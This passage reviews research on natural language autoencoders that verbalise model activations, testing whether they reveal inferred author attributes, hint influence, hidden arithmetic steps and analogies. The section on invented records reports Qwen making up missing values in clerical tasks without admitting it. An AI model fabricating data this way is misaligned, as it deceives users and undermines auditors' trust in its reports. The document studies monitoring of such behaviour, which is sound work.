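The predictors that gained nothing from activation tools on prompt edits were all very capable language models, and a weaker model may gain more. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge a blogger's age, a book's period and a writer's native language. Qwen usually did better from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the text itself. This is among the strongest evidence for activation readers, because the baseline had the complete text and Qwen's own weights.

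### Age, period and native language

Bazzani and Mossing looked for attributes that help a model predict the next word but that nobody is likely to train an assistant to state. They removed documents that state or directly imply the attribute, which left mostly style and subject matter as clues.

| Attribute | Texts | Possible answers | Activations described per text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
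| Blogger's age | 901 posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 and over | 8 | 33% |
| Book's period | 996 excerpts | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 | 4 | 33% |
| Writer's native language | 849 English essays | Nine languages | 5 | 11% |

The NLA read layer 24 at randomly chosen positions and wrote eight descriptions of each activation. Qwen then answered 32 wordings of each question, once from the text and once from the descriptions. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions. The study's main scores give each possible answer equal weight, so always giving the most common answer scores no better than chance.

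A single badly chosen question can make asking the model look useless, as it did with the gender models. Here the advantage holds for nearly all of 32 wordings, so it is not an accident of phrasing. But all 32 are versions of one request. The forum post *Truesight* suggests that training may have taught models that guessing people's demographics aloud is rude. It recommends making the model choose from fixed options, or comparing the probabilities it gives to each option. Bazzani and Mossing report no test of Qwen's probabilities, which might have revealed more than its written answers.

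The descriptions also had advantages unrelated to activations. Qwen received 64 of them for each blog post, 32 for each book excerpt and 40 for each essay, so errors in one description could cancel out errors in another. Before the verbalizer's reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing also fine-tuned it on notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written after reading web texts. These notes listed the two or three features most useful for predicting what comes next, which would be likely to include a text's period and genre. A copy of Qwen with the same fine-tuning, but reading text instead of activations, might write equally helpful notes, but the study does not include this baseline.

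As with the fact questions, Qwen computes much the same activations itself when it reads the text. So apart from what the verbalizer learned in training, the descriptions contain only information that Qwen already had, including some that it failed to use when asked.

### Weak readers and strong readers

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the texts, without any descriptions, to Claude Opus 4.8. It was much more accurate. If $a$ stands for accuracy, the overall order is

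$$a(\text{Qwen, text}) < a(\text{Qwen, descriptions}) < a(\text{Opus, text})$$

The left-hand inequality concerns what the target model can report, and the right-hand one concerns what an available reader can infer. An auditor who wants to know a writer's native language should give the text to Opus and needs no activations. An auditor who wants to know what Qwen has inferred about a user can't rely on Opus, which may infer things that Qwen did not. Asking Qwen is not enough either, because these tests suggest that Qwen can represent an attribute and still fail to name it.

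The NLA is more useful to the second auditor, but its descriptions don't prove what Qwen represents. The verbalizer could recover some of the text and infer the period from that. A linear probe that found the attribute in the same activations would reduce this concern, but the study does not report one. The same concern applies to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that their NLAs named users' gender or occupation when it could be inferred from context.

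Opus might do better with both the text and the descriptions, but the study does not report such a test. Age leaves the most room for improvement, because Opus was much worse at judging age than period or native language. But better NLAs made no difference for age, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that Qwen's activations contain little information about it.

If the target is the most capable model available, no stronger model can serve as the baseline. The test would then need different attributes, because a model like Opus can already name these from the text. Bazzani and Mossing suggest choosing attributes that help with prediction but that the audited model can't reliably state. If the descriptions won on such a target, that would be more valuable than the win on Qwen, because an auditor couldn't get the same answer by switching to a better text reader.

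### What better reconstruction buys

Better reconstruction does not always make an NLA's descriptions more useful. Every score in the study rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the score on book periods fell while reconstruction kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the text word for word would also satisfy the training objective. One of their variants, which reads activations from twelve consecutive positions, tends to do this. Its descriptions share an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the text. It explained 64 percent of the variance in the activations, while the twelve-position NLA explained about 80 percent. Twelve tokens of the text are therefore enough to achieve most of that NLA's reconstruction score.

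*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme case, an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that began its training on implausible statements. It reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary NLA, although 99.3 percent of the statements it produced were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is true, and tests with known answers are still necessary.

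### Invented records and misleading hints

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal facts about Qwen's own behavior, as well as facts about a text's author such as age and native language. They built 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or checking a status, that were impossible because required information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing value and did not admit it. Some of the NLA's descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Transcripts without fabrication triggered a false alarm only about 1 percent of the time.

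The test does not show that activations are needed to detect the made-up value, because a careful reader of the transcript might notice that the value had no source. The descriptions address the narrower question of whether Qwen represented the value as made up or simply made a mistake. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

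The hint-influence test concerns what Qwen would have done under different conditions. Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. An item counts as influenced if Qwen picks the marked option but answers correctly without the misleading square. It counts as not influenced if Qwen gives the same wrong answer either way. Qwen answers each version five times, and the researchers drop items on which fewer than four answers agree. This leaves 438 items of each kind, matched for difficulty so that a question's difficulty doesn't reveal its label.

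Opus reads the NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 other descriptions labelled as influenced or not, and estimates the probability that the hint changed the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used similar prompts, but they asked whether the square marked correct answers, which anyone can check in the text. Here, the answer is not in the text, and improving the NLA did not help.

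An independent experiment helps distinguish whether the activations lack the information or the NLA leaves it out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood gave a Qwen and a Gemma model opinion-survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people had chosen it. Sood then trained a simple word-frequency classifier to predict from the NLA's descriptions whether the pressure had changed the answer, and a linear probe to predict the same thing from the activations being described. Both are scored by AUC.

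| Information used | User's stated preference | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The descriptions did no better than the bare answer, even though they almost perfectly revealed which answer the model gave, with an AUC of at least 0.98. The probe did better, so the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. Sood also appended a sentence to each description saying either that the user's opinion had moved the model or that it had not. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, so training would do little to teach an NLA to report whether the opinion had moved the model.

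The probe's result of 0.859 is evidence against the idea that activations contain almost nothing about counterfactuals, at least for claimed majorities. It does not show an uplift over a strong text reader. Sood compared the descriptions with the question text and with the answer, but did not train a capable language model on the full prompt, the answer and the same labels. A probe also learns to detect one thing chosen in advance, while an NLA must select what to mention.

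### Arithmetic without written steps

Hidden reasoning is becoming more important as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their working. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. If an activation reader could recover the unwritten steps, it would supply information that the transcript doesn't contain.

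Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested this on about 900 competition problems, mostly for US middle schools. The target models had to answer immediately. To help them, the prompt contained ten solved examples and stated each problem five times. The NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B described the activation at the last position before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions.

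The Qwen descriptions were nearly useless. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma and Llama each answered 45 correctly, with these results:

| The description | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
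| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions concerns the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It gives the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. These steps are correct, but a student who saw only the problem would write the same ones. A verbalizer that recovered the problem from the activation could also produce them, even if Gemma had reached 2 in some other way.

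Hu and Greenblatt therefore tested whether the descriptions contain more than a good guess. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten example descriptions and had it invent new ones from the problem statements alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction of the activation than the NLA's real one, but the best of ten did as well. Choosing the best of ten requires the true activation, so this baseline did use some information from the activations. Still, the NLA's reconstruction accuracy is not high enough to show that it read the steps instead of guessing them.

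An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B showed the same issue more clearly. Given activations from the problem text, it wrote fluent solutions that reached the correct answer. It did this about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle seems to have been solving the problems itself.

Wrong answers make a better test, because the standard method doesn't lead to them and an unusual mistake is harder to guess. On the easiest problems, the descriptions gave even a hint of a mistake for only 6 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and 3 percent of Llama's. Across all 763 problems that Gemma got wrong, only two descriptions showed with reasonable confidence what had happened.

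In one of these, the task was to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The correct answer is 6, and Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. However, Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the description. When Gemma had to invent ten descriptions from the problem and the wrong answer, three of them mentioned Carmichael numbers.

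Hu and Greenblatt also tried to correct such mistakes by editing the description, rebuilding the activation from it and adding the difference to Gemma's activations. This produced the right answer to the Carmichael problem. But across 65 promising cases, the edit written for a problem gave the right answer 11 times, and an edit taken from another problem at random did so 10 times. Disturbing the model was often enough to correct its answer, so the corrections are little evidence that the descriptions had identified the real mistakes.

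A more basic limit appeared when only the price was changed in a problem about how many cans of soup one can buy for a dollar. For all three NLAs, the average activation across the different prices was a better estimate of each activation than the NLA's reconstruction. This matters because a description of arithmetic has to get details as small as the price right. Gemma's NLA did respond to the price, so its descriptions carry some of this detail, but Qwen's showed no sign of responding.

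These results don't prove that the NLAs invented the steps. Gemma and Llama may have computed few intermediate values, which would leave little to read. The large gap between right and wrong answers fits that explanation, since a model that solved a problem is more likely to have computed its steps. The gap fits guessing by the NLAs equally well, because plausible steps are easier to invent for a correct answer.

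Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 4,913 mathematics problems but did less to control for guessable steps. Their judge saw the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer, and gave credit if any of five descriptions named a plausible technique. An NLA could pass by recognising the type of problem and naming the usual method. The score fell with longer training, as it did for book periods, so a high score would not indicate better reconstruction either.

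### Removing answers that one word gives away

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October 2026, deals with guessable answers more directly. It tests NLAs on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Baghdad is to Iraq". The researchers take the target model's activations for the first three words and combine them:

$$h = h_{\text{France}} + h_{\text{Baghdad}} - h_{\text{Paris}}$$

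They then checked whether the NLA's description of $h$ contained "Iraq". They made 30,176 such combinations from 573 word pairs and sampled four descriptions of each. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions contained the missing word.

However, the NLA may mention "Iraq" when given the activation for "Baghdad", without any arithmetic. The researchers therefore had the NLA describe the activation for "Baghdad" alone, did the same for the other analogies, and dropped every analogy for which any of these descriptions mentioned the answer. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that name the missing word before and after this filtering. It covers activations at the word itself and at the marker just after it, which opens the assistant's turn.

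| Activations from | Analogies counted | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words | All | 79.8 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 80.7 |
| The words | Not given away | 79.4 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 |
| The marker | All | 53.7 | 73.5 | 84.3 | 92.9 |
| The marker | Not given away | 46.1 | 39.8 | 70.1 | 88.5 |

The control is needed to distinguish the results at the words from those at the marker. It changes little at the words but cuts the result for Gemma 3 12B at the marker almost in half, so a good part of the original 73.5 percent may have come from association with one input word.

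A weak association can go undetected in four descriptions. If "Baghdad" alone led to "Iraq" in a fifth of descriptions, the analogy would still pass the filter with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. But an association that weak could not produce a success rate near 80 percent, so it does not explain the result at the words.

The control covers only one of the three words. "France" and "Baghdad" together may suggest "Iraq" even without subtracting "Paris", which could be tested by running the NLA on the sum of those two activations. The paper also has evidence that makes it less likely that the NLA simply names the input words and then something related. For activations taken at the words, descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the answer even more often, 91 to 95 percent of the time.

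The target model never computed these combined vectors, so the analogies test the NLA rather than which facts the target model encodes. The verbalizer also encodes the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, so it may complete the analogy itself from a vector that represents little more than "country" and "Baghdad".

A similar filter would suit hidden arithmetic. A model without access to the activations could write the likely steps for each problem, and the graders would then count only the steps it had missed. As with Qwen's changes of course, that count alone would not measure uplift.
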